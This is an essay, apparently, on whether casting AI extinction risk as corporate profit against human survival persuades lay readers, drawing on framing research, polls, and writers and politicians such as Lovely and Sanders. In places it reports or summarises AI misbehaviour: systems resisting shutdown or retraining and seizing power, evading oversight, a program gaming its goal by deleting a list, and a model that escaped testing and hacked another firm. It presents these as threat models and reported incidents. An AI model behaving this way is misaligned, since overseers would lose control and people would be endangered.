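# Does describing AI risk as company profit against human survival persuade newcomers or put them off?

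## The frame, the danger it describes and the ways a reader can respond

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. It has been an ordinary news topic since 2023, and writers addressing a general audience often use the profit-versus-humanity frame, in which a few companies want profit and everyone else would be harmed if the machines got out of control. Campaigners disagree about how this frame affects a lay audience, meaning people with little or no earlier exposure to arguments about extinction from AI. It might make the danger easier to believe, or make it sound like one more complaint about big business. It might also lead people to look for better arguments themselves. No published randomised experiment appears to have isolated the frame's effect, so any answer has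 to rely on related evidence, which is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the frame contains.

### The extinction argument

The argument that AI threatens human survival does not depend on anyone having bad motives. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the question for two decades, presents a plain version that runs roughly as follows. Nothing stops AI at the level of human ability, so companies that set out to build systems able to do anything a person can do will probably end up with systems that do it far better. Such systems will pursue goals as a chess program pursues a win, finding another route whatever the opponent plays, without needing feelings or wishes. Developers do not write these goals in by hand. They train a network until its behaviour looks right, but good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what the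 system will pursue once it is more capable than its trainers. If the goal is wrong, people become obstacles because they might switch the system off or retrain it. Nearly any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and power. A system that outdid people in science, economics and war would win the resulting conflict, and people would permanently lose control or die.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Few others go so high. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for a mass audience, collected guesses that run from 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome (Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy), while Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN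 that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a broader sample, a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. A newcomer therefore meets a claim that many experts take seriously but none can measure. People in that position tend to rely on cues about who is talking and why, so a story about motives could do much to persuade them or put them off.

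The argument reached mass news on 30 May 2023 with the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement was a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence is 22 words long and includes no account of how AI might cause extinction or who would be responsible. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that it was deliberately kept this short so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign it.

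The first day's coverage already contained the elements of the profit-versus-humanity frame, including a culprit, before any campaigner had shaped it. Roose observed that the industry's leaders were in the odd position of warning about a technology that many of them were "furiously racing" to build before their competitors did. Opinions differ on how widely the news spread. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* credits the statement with making extinction from AI a respectable subject, and shows it to officials and business leaders in talks. CNN complained that week that most newsrooms had treated it as just another headline, and that some had left it off their homepages.

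### What a frame is

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave communication research its standard definition. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. Communicators can use framing to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of this. In Entman's example, the Cold War frame in American news, journalists presented a distant civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. What a communicator omits matters as much as what they include. A frame in a text also doesn't determine how readers respond, because they bring their own ideas and may notice something the writer barely mentioned or miss what the writer stressed.

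Psychologists also use the word "frame" in a narrower sense, and people who confuse the two senses come to expect too much from framing. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In that group 22% took the certain option, 50 percentage points fewer than in the first.

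The profit-versus-humanity frame is an emphasis frame, meaning that the writer stresses one part of an issue and so gives the reader different content, not the same content reworded. Entman borrows an example from Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Somebody who changes their mind after reading about company motives may only have taken in a new consideration, whereas students who switch programmes when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved have contradicted themselves. The 50-point swing among those students is therefore no guide to how much reading about company motives would change people's minds.

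In their 2007 review *Framing Theory*, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman treat an attitude as a weighted sum, A = Σ vᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is how a person rates something on consideration i and wᵢ is how much that consideration counts. Emphasis effects come largely from changes in the weights. To use invented numbers, someone might rate strict limits on AI companies +4 for restraining greedy firms and −2 for slowing down useful products. With equal weights of 0.5, the person's attitude to the limits is +1. If a text about greed shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the attitude rises to +2.8.

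Support has nearly tripled, even though the calculation did not include the person's view on whether AI could kill everyone. That view is a factual belief, and changing the weights does not directly change it. To shift it, the frame has to work in some other way, for instance by changing how much the reader trusts the people who give the warning.

### Two claims in one story

A writer who uses the frame makes two claims. The danger claim is that AI could lead to human extinction or permanent loss of control. The motive claim is that companies keep building it for commercial reasons.

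The claim about danger and the claim about motive don't depend on each other, and people hold them separately. Axios made both in one article, explaining how a rogue system might evade oversight and then noting that shareholders and investors press the companies to build fast. MIRI's argument would hold even if every laboratory were a charity. A person can also accept the danger and think the builders carry on mainly because they fear a less careful rival, in China or closer to home. Others may accept only the claim about motive. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to the power of "ruthless private companies" whether or not AI causes extinction.

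The claims are hard to separate in one case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between active loss of control, in which systems work against human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions until nobody can follow them well enough to intervene. Competitive pressure is one reason people hand them over, so competition is part of the danger in the passive case. A writer who omits it to stay neutral leaves out part of how control is lost.

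The motive claim in the frame is that companies build AI for profit. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, instead applies the profit motive to extinction warnings, which he treats as advertising. A newcomer who has just read that these companies will do anything for money may well confuse the two ideas.

Two specimen paragraphs on the same events make the difference concrete. The first does without the frame:

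In May 2023 more than 350 AI researchers, engineers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are competing to build more capable systems. Many who share the worry think that a system more capable than people could pursue a goal nobody intended and resist being switched off. Nobody yet knows how to rule that out.

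The second uses it:

> In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives who signed a warning about human extinction from AI. The three then went back to building it. Nobody yet knows how to stop a system more capable than people from pursuing a goal nobody intended or resisting attempts to switch it off. The three companies are racing to build one anyway because the winner stands to make a fortune for its investors, even though everyone dies if the gamble fails.

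Set against Entman's four functions, the paragraphs come apart like this:

| | Without the frame | With the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Nobody can yet control a system more capable than people | Companies are gambling with everyone's lives |
| Cause | A gap in knowledge | The hope of a fortune |
| Moral judgement | None | The companies are reckless |
| Remedy a reader would infer | Research into control | Someone outside the companies has to stop them |

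Both paragraphs describe the same events, but the framed one adds a clause about a fortune. That clause is an inference, because Roose reported a race and Axios reported pressure from investors, but neither showed that these particular people carry on for the money. The framed paragraph also puts the chief executives first, so a reader who stops early will think the warning came from company bosses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists many signers who have no AI company, including professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and the framed version pushes them into the background. Its flat "everyone dies" also drops the uncertainty. An experimenter who compared only these two paragraphs could not tell which of the changes had moved the readers.

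The framed version also does not fit neatly into any one of the stories that journalists already tell about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes earlier work that sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that faster development is better. The profit-versus-humanity frame combines the danger from the existential risk narrative with an accusation against companies that fits coverage of immediate harms equally well. A reader who knows only that coverage may recognise the accusation and overlook the danger to human survival.

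### Acceptance, dismissal, redirection

A newcomer who finishes the framed paragraph can respond with acceptance, dismissal or redirection. Acceptance means believing the danger is real. Dismissal means rejecting it as science fiction or hype. Redirection means becoming angry at the companies without coming to believe that AI could kill everyone.

Redirection is easy to find in print. Lennard (2026) wrote *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* in September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown. She argued that, whatever the executives really believed, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms already under way, such as those from data centres and military AI. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, combined dismissal with redirection, arguing that the warnings impress investors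 and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. These essays show that the position is coherent, but they are poor evidence of how many ordinary newcomers adopt it, because Lennard and Marx are professional critics.

The same person can show both dismissal and redirection, so a survey needs at least two questions to sort its readers, one about belief in the danger and one about blame. People who accept the danger may or may not be furious at the companies. Worry about extinction also does not have to displace worry about the harms Lennard has in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. That finding is about extinction narratives in general and does not show how people respond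 when the narrative also casts companies as villains.

Any of these responses can change through information seeking, which here means looking for more on the subject after first meeting it. For example, Zeteo published Marx's essay as one of a pair, a day after the AI researcher Nate Soares had argued there that the threat is real. Readers of either essay were one click from the opposing case. Entman gives some reason to expect that most would not click. He wrote that people can supply facts and connections that a text lacks, but that on most political matters they are not informed or active enough to do so, and the frame in front of them has a strong influence. An experiment that measures responses immediately after reading will miss the effect of anything readers find later.

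### Belief, salience and action

Researchers can measure a reader's response as belief, salience or action, and the results may not agree. Pollsters measure belief by asking people how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Salience is how high people rank the issue among the problems they care about. Action is what they then do, such as writing to a legislator, changing how they vote or giving up a product.

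Respondents can easily agree that preventing extinction should be a priority when a survey lists no other issue. For AI to become salient, it has to displace other concerns, such as prices or healthcare. Action takes time or money, and some idea of what would help. A person can sincerely put the odds of extinction at one in five and do nothing because nothing seems worth doing. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) illustrates the gap between agreement and action with a YouGov survey from October 2025, in which 53% of American adults thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots called them helpful. Those answers are compatible because a useful product can be dangerous, and one person's use of it barely alters the danger.

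Belief about AI risk has several parts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March, with separate questions about perceived risk, confidence and the priority that reducing the risk deserves. A text could make someone surer of their estimate of the risk, or persuade them that reducing it deserves higher priority, without changing the estimate itself.

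The profit-versus-humanity frame could plausibly move these measures in different directions, since anger gets people to act and doesn't depend on believing in extinction. One reader might dismiss the claim about extinction but still phone a legislator to demand limits on AI companies. That reader has done more than someone who tells a pollster the danger is real and then does nothing about it. But in a study that measured only belief, the caller would count as a failure of the frame.

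## The view that the frame makes the danger easier to believe

A newcomer who hears that AI might kill everyone will naturally ask why people are building it when they would die too. Supporters of the profit-versus-humanity frame think it offers an answer that most people find familiar, and that having an answer makes the danger more credible. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) makes the fullest case of this kind in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin.

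### Lovely's case to the left

Lovely wrote for socialists, who in his view talked about biased algorithms and lost jobs but hardly ever about extinction. He set out the extinction argument at length and explained why companies carry on regardless, without assuming that anyone involved is evil. A developer at a leading laboratory told him that the people in charge mostly want profit as a way to raise funds, because they expect AI to make money pointless, but that investors then press for returns. Google declared a "code red" after a rival search engine launched with OpenAI's technology, and rushed out its own chatbot over staff objections. Lovely also quoted Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who doubted that intentions particularly matter under such intense competition.

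The article ends with the words "it's capitalism versus humanity". Lovely put the point less starkly in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary for his newsletter Obsolete. People worried about extinction and people worried about AI's existing harms had been attacking each other, and he thought this hid a "more meaningful divide" between those who want AI to be more profitable and those who want it to be more human. This framing is well suited to his audience, because a reader who already blames technology companies for discriminatory software can blame the same companies for the risk of extinction without changing sides. Ajeya Cotra, who then researched AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that worrying about extinction was "a very anti-industry belief to have", since companies making something that could kill everybody ought to face very strict laws.

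Lovely also compares corporations with the machines they are building. Engineers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. One program that was meant to fix sorting errors in a list deleted the list, which left no errors. A company that maximises profit can behave similarly, poisoning a river because clean water doesn't appear in its accounts. The AI Objectives Institute, a research group that Lovely cites, treats capitalism and AI as two examples of a misaligned optimiser, a process that pushes hard on one measure at the expense of everything else people care about. Lovely uses the comparison to answer the suggestion that people could unplug a dangerous system. He thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange, because by the time an AI was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

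Comparing AI to a corporation is relevant to the danger of AI as well as the motives of the companies building it, which makes the comparison more useful than a complaint about greed. It gives newcomers a familiar example of something people made that pursues a narrow goal and resists correction. Its weakness is that corporations have existed for centuries without killing everyone. They depend on workers and customers, and courts can break them up. Someone who takes the comparison seriously could reasonably conclude that AI will do about as much harm as an oil company, and that this harm will be severe but survivable.

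Lovely's best illustration is also a less clear win for money over safety than the frame suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity and none to investors, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to the entire staff. Most of them threatened to accept, and Altman was back within a week. But Lovely reports that, according to later accounts, the board fired Altman because it had stopped trusting him, not because of any immediate worry about safety.

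One reader of Lovely's summary called it by far the strongest argument for taking the problem seriously that they had seen tailored to leftists, but hoped that the references to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI safety, wouldn't put those leftists off. The reader expected the article to persuade other people, so this praise is weak evidence that it did. More than two and a half years later, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips was still disagreeing with the many people on the left who call such warnings criti-hype, meaning criticism of a technology that repeats and so promotes exaggerated claims about its power. The frame had clearly not persuaded the left by then, though no single magazine article could have settled that dispute.

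### Why would anyone build it?

Lovely doesn't offer a theory of persuasion, but the reasoning behind his approach is roughly that a profit motive makes the danger easier to believe. Newcomers who ask why anyone would build something that might kill them hear that companies could make a fortune from it. Most people already know that explanation from stories about tobacco or oil, and Lovely points to ExxonMobil, whose scientists had established by 1977 that its product warmed the planet. The profit motive gives the danger a cause, someone responsible and a familiar remedy, since governments already regulate companies that endanger the public.

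Some people treat the fact that companies are building AI as evidence that the danger isn't real. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, said in a debate on extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it."

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the motive claim could help. Suppose that a newcomer has heard the extinction argument and puts the chance that advanced AI would be deadly at 10%. They assume that companies would certainly build it if it were safe, but that there is only a one-in-ten chance they would build it if it were deadly. Then they learn that companies are building it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is deadly falls to

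(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. Now somebody explains the money and the race, and the newcomer decides that the companies would go ahead with a deadly system nine times out of ten. With 0.9 in place of the one-in-ten figure, the result is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%.

The newcomer's estimate has gone up eightfold without any new information about machines. This large increase supports Lovely's approach. But the motive claim can't raise the estimate above 10%, even if the newcomer becomes certain that the companies would build anything, however dangerous. It removes a reason for doubt without making the extinction argument itself more convincing. So the frame should help most with people who have heard that argument but doubt that companies would build something so dangerous, and very little with people who have never heard a reason to think AI could be deadly.

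People don't update by Bayes' rule, and a story with a villain may well convince them more than the probabilities justify. A detailed story often feels more likely than a bare claim, even though added detail can't make it more probable. For example, "AI kills everyone because companies chased profit" can't be more likely than "AI kills everyone". A reader who later notices that they were persuaded by good storytelling may feel cheated.

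Other explanations could also answer the newcomer's question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take it up in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page starts with the cynical answer, that an engineer may think everyone will probably die whatever he does, so he might as well get rich first. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in this, since some people in the industry say almost exactly that. They cite Elon Musk, who once called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then decided that it was coming anyway and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But they think the cynical answer is overstated and that other things explain most of the behaviour.

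One explanation is that the field has grown used to terrible odds. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance that a bridge will suffer a serious structural failure over fifty years, while Dario Amodei continues to work at Anthropic despite estimating a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. Founders also tend to be optimists, like a contractor who has never built a bridge and expects the job to be easy. Many of those who talk about the end of the world may not believe in it the way they believe in looking for traffic before crossing a road. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the people who understood the threat didn't start AI companies, which left the field to those who had persuaded themselves it would be fine.

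This account has a persuasive advantage because it also explains executives who seem sincere. A newcomer who has heard only about greed may be confused by an interview in which a chief executive talks movingly about curing disease, but wishful thinking would explain it. Lovely's article also reports motives besides profit, though its closing slogan is cruder than its reporting. When Lovely asks why anyone would build a "doom machine", the entrepreneur Connor Leahy talks about the appeal of becoming king of the earth, and about technologists who would gamble with everybody's life for a chance to live forever.

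The two accounts are more alike than they seem, though. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is not historically unusual for people to do something self-destructive when it is hugely profitable in the short term and the harm is obscure. On this view, profit gives people a reason to believe comforting things. A writer with room for one sentence could say that people find it hard to see a danger when they stand to make a fortune by overlooking it, which is nearly as short as "they're doing it for the money" and probably more accurate.

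### Bernie Sanders and the politics of the frame

The most prominent politician to use the frame is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. In September 2026 he became the first well-known American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that AI companies are losing control of their products and that humanity's future must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". It calls for a ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman co-sponsoring the bill, made the familiar complaint that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the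 average food truck.

Sanders gives the danger of extinction more weight in some articles than in others. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published in the Wall Street Journal, he says billionaires are investing in AI "to expand their own wealth and power". He then covers jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills before reaching extinction, which gets a short paragraph quoting two scientists. As a remedy, he proposes a moratorium on new data centres. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he compares the promises made for AI with those that business made for free trade in the 1990s. This comparison is the clearest example of the appeal to a familiar story, and the danger it describes is to wages.

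His open letter of August 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, hardly mentions money except to note how much the companies are investing (Sanders, 2026). He lists recent incidents, including an OpenAI model that got out of the company's control and hacked into another firm's computers, and then quotes each company's promise to stop or delay if its systems became too dangerous. He accuses the companies of breaking those promises. Readers can check that accusation without having to guess whether the companies are greedy, and the incidents give them some reason to think the systems are hard to control. Of Sanders's texts, this letter is probably the most likely to change a sceptic's mind about the danger.

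In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, reported that he was building a political strategy around human survival and the ban. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, treated the speech as a preview of their plans for it. Many people will therefore first meet the extinction argument in Sanders's version. A successful politician's choice of words is some evidence that they appeal to his supporters, but it is weak evidence that they make anyone believe the extinction argument, because he can win a vote on data centres without convincing people of it.

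### How much distrust there is to draw on

The frame depends on people being ready to think badly of technology companies, and a great many Americans are. In a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see Big Tech as greater threat to US* (2026), 52% named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% named big government. In 2019, 58% had named government and 35% Big Tech, so the gap moved by 28 points in seven years. Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests.

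*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, reports wider public distrust. In an online survey of 6,265 people in December 2025, 64% said that things in America are rigged for the elite, and 26% said that they are mostly fair. In another survey, of 2,716 people in March 2026, 67% distrusted the claim by government and technology industry leaders that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 26% trusted it.

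These conditions help a writer explain why a company might run a terrible risk, though they help less with some audiences than others. Blue Rose found that 88% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 thought the system was rigged. Among Trump voters, 41% thought so and 47% thought it was mostly fair. The Fox result is also a problem for the last step in the argument, where the newcomer recognises regulation as the remedy. Nearly half of the voters in the Fox poll thought government was the bigger threat, and some of them may find a powerful new federal agency about as alarming as the companies it would supervise.

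Conservatives can use the frame too. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes efforts to stop states from regulating AI. They showed people statements by public figures with the names removed. The one closest to the frame came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, who said that AI is working against the working man and "to install a rich and powerful elite". Here is how many voters agreed with each statement:

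| Speaker | What the statement said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI serves a rich elite and undermines America | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

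Hawley's attack on the elite got more agreement than any statement in favour of the industry, but 16 points less than the pope's call for AI's builders to exercise moral discernment, which accuses nobody. That gap doesn't mean much, because few people object to moral discernment, while Hawley's statement makes several strong claims at once. People can also agree with a statement without being changed by it. None of the five statements mentions extinction, so the survey shows how many people would accept the frame's claim about who is to blame, but not whether they would accept its claim about the danger.

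### Keeping the villain and dropping the danger

As distrust of Big Tech grew in the Fox poll, the share of voters who described AI as frightening or dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, and the share who called it innovative or helpful doubled to 14%. If distrust of companies led people to fear AI, that fear should have risen too. Fox News sorted people's descriptions of AI into categories, so someone counted under "helpful" might still have agreed that it was dangerous if asked directly. The poll also predates the incidents that Sanders listed in August. Even so, suspicion of the industry can evidently rise a lot without making people more afraid of its products.

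Blue Rose asked a question closer to the danger, and 69% of respondents thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people. But "harmful" could mean unemployment as easily as extinction. When the firm asked about issues in general, AI ranked 29th out of 39 in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year.

Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who is suing several AI companies, shows that someone can fully accept the motive claim and still dismiss the danger of extinction. In *Extinction-level capitalism* he argues that AI will concentrate wealth until ordinary people lose their economic value and then their political power, even if the technology works exactly as intended. He calls literal extinction "esoteric" and compares it to a lightning strike. He thinks talk of killer machines hides the slower, more likely harm. His argument that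 capitalism threatens humanity doesn't depend on rogue AI, and the word "extinction" in his title refers to the end of a way of life.

Voters seem to find it easy to act on that kind of story. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that they passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections. People can oppose a data centre for many reasons, such as noise or the price of electricity, without having any opinion on superintelligence. Populist messages about AI also did well in Blue Rose's survey experiments, which tested more than a thousand videos between January 2025 and March 2026. They raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In the firm's sample script, the villains are "mega-corporations" that will fire everyone and keep the profits, and the frightening future is mass unemployment.

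Lovely's later work has moved in this direction. His book *Obsolete* (2026) describes a tiny group of people trying to make everyone else obsolete by building machines that produce labour. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), admitted that this could sound tendentious or even paranoid, but pointed out that the companies have been remarkably candid about wanting to do away with human labour. That makes the claim easier to defend than extinction. A reader can also accept it completely while thinking that the machines will stay under their owners' control.

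The book reached at least one sceptic. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post asking for advance orders, Lovely quotes a friend who felt a "deep, visceral distrust of AI companies" but had never directly faced the story of AI or how the technology worked, and who felt drawn into a vision they had kept out of their head for years. A friend's praise in an advertisement is very weak evidence. But the friend already distrusted the companies, and hadn't looked at the danger until they read a book that explained the technology as well as the companies. Sanders's article in the Wall Street Journal has plenty about billionaires but no explanation of how an AI might escape control, so a reader who starts with the same distrust could easily finish it without learning why AI might be dangerous.

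## The view that the frame gives readers a reason to dismiss the danger

Someone who distrusts AI companies can easily believe that they would build something deadly for money. That distrust also gives them a reason to doubt the companies' leaders when they say AI might kill everyone. Some critics start from the same premise as Lovely and Sanders, that the companies are driven by profit, and conclude that the extinction warnings themselves serve the companies' business interests. If newcomers reason the same way, the profit-versus-humanity frame could give them an excuse to dismiss the danger.

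*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) covers earlier versions of this accusation, from critics who thought Elon Musk was raising fears about AI to increase sales or win the technical race. It counters that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him, which suggests that he was worried but doesn't show that he gained nothing. Critics have mostly made their case in the media, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops it rigorously. A burst of essays followed in September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

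### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, aimed at other critics of technology. A company announces that its software can do something astonishing, and a critic writes that this would be terrible without checking whether the software can do it. People who read both come away believing that the software works.

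*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers claim, describes how the European Union's AI Act dealt with emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people are feeling. Early drafts addressed the fear that it would manipulate emotions on a mass scale, until campaigners got legislators to concentrate on the harm it was actually doing. A law against the imagined danger would have done little for a job applicant whom the software had misjudged. Vinsel made a related complaint in 2024, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*. He criticised progressive academics for studying the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of technologies that already hurt people.

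By 2026 some writers were using "criti-hype" differently. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, applies it to companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to promote them. Vinsel's original meaning is more awkward for campaigners, because it can apply to them too. A writer who warns that greedy companies are about to build a machine that kills everyone is spreading criti-hype if the companies can't build it, however much he dislikes them. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore assumes that the technology is weaker than the warning implies, and that assumption still needs evidence.

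### Warnings as advertising

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, gives the clearest account of how a warning about extinction could help a company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars. Companies worth that much need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and little sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He jokes that software capable of that can surely handle some work emails. He thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, but he doesn't say that the risk is false or that the people who give the warnings mean to advertise.

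The British socialist writer Richard Seymour makes a more political version of this case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a machine that might destroy everyone seems to deserve a massive share of society's resources. The danger also gives conscientious people a reason to build it, since they can say they must get there before the unscrupulous do. Some history supports him, since fears of this kind were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and their warnings could still serve as advertising if they are sincere.

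Noah Smith, an economics blogger, finds it hard to believe that fear is a sales technique. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a Cursed Microwave that cooks perfectly but leaves the whole family unable to work again and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith would see the man out and call the FBI. Cal Newport, a critic of the warnings, makes a similar comparison in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. He calls such announcements "doom trolling".

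Neither comparison fully answers Serazio's argument. Catching fire doesn't make a truck better, but an AI that could defeat all of humanity would have to be very capable, so a buyer might take the danger as a sign of quality. Smith also defends the companies less than his title suggests. He thinks the extinction warning is the less insane half of their pitch, because he takes them to mean that their version is less likely to kill people and that regulation could reduce the danger. He thinks their blunder is the other half, telling people that AI will make them economically useless.

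A better objection is that the advertisement works only on people who half believe it. An investor who expected a one-in-ten chance of dying, along with everyone he knew, would care little about the returns. Voters who believed the same thing would shut the companies down. A company that used extinction as marketing would have to impress people without frightening them into action, and it's hard to see how anyone could plan that reliably.

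In Washington, at least, the warnings have been poorly received. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that even officials who favour AI wished the industry's leaders would shut up and build their products safely. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Dario Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary", and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. A warning could still raise a company's share price while losing the company support in Congress, because politicians aren't investors. The companies don't seem to rely on fear in their paid advertising, though. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which are ordinary selling points for business software.

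A weaker version of the claim that AI companies' warnings are advertising is defensible. Warnings can make a product sound impressive, and people who own shares in AI companies may benefit from that whatever they intend. To show that companies warn *because* it is profitable, a critic would need evidence such as internal marketing plans, or investors who put in money because of a warning.

### Warnings as a distraction

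Marx, like Lennard, sees extinction warnings as a distraction from the damage AI companies already do. Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) lists several neglected harms, including fraud, child abuse images and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks existential warnings may act as a smokescreen whether or not anybody intends it. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggerating what AI can do has caused some of this harm by encouraging its use in war and health care before it is ready.

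Ball also thinks the usual language excuses companies. When an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked into another firm, journalists wrote that it had "gone rogue", as if nobody had been in charge. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball's criticism is fair for many extinction warnings, but it largely doesn't apply to the profit-versus-humanity frame, which blames reckless companies for the danger.

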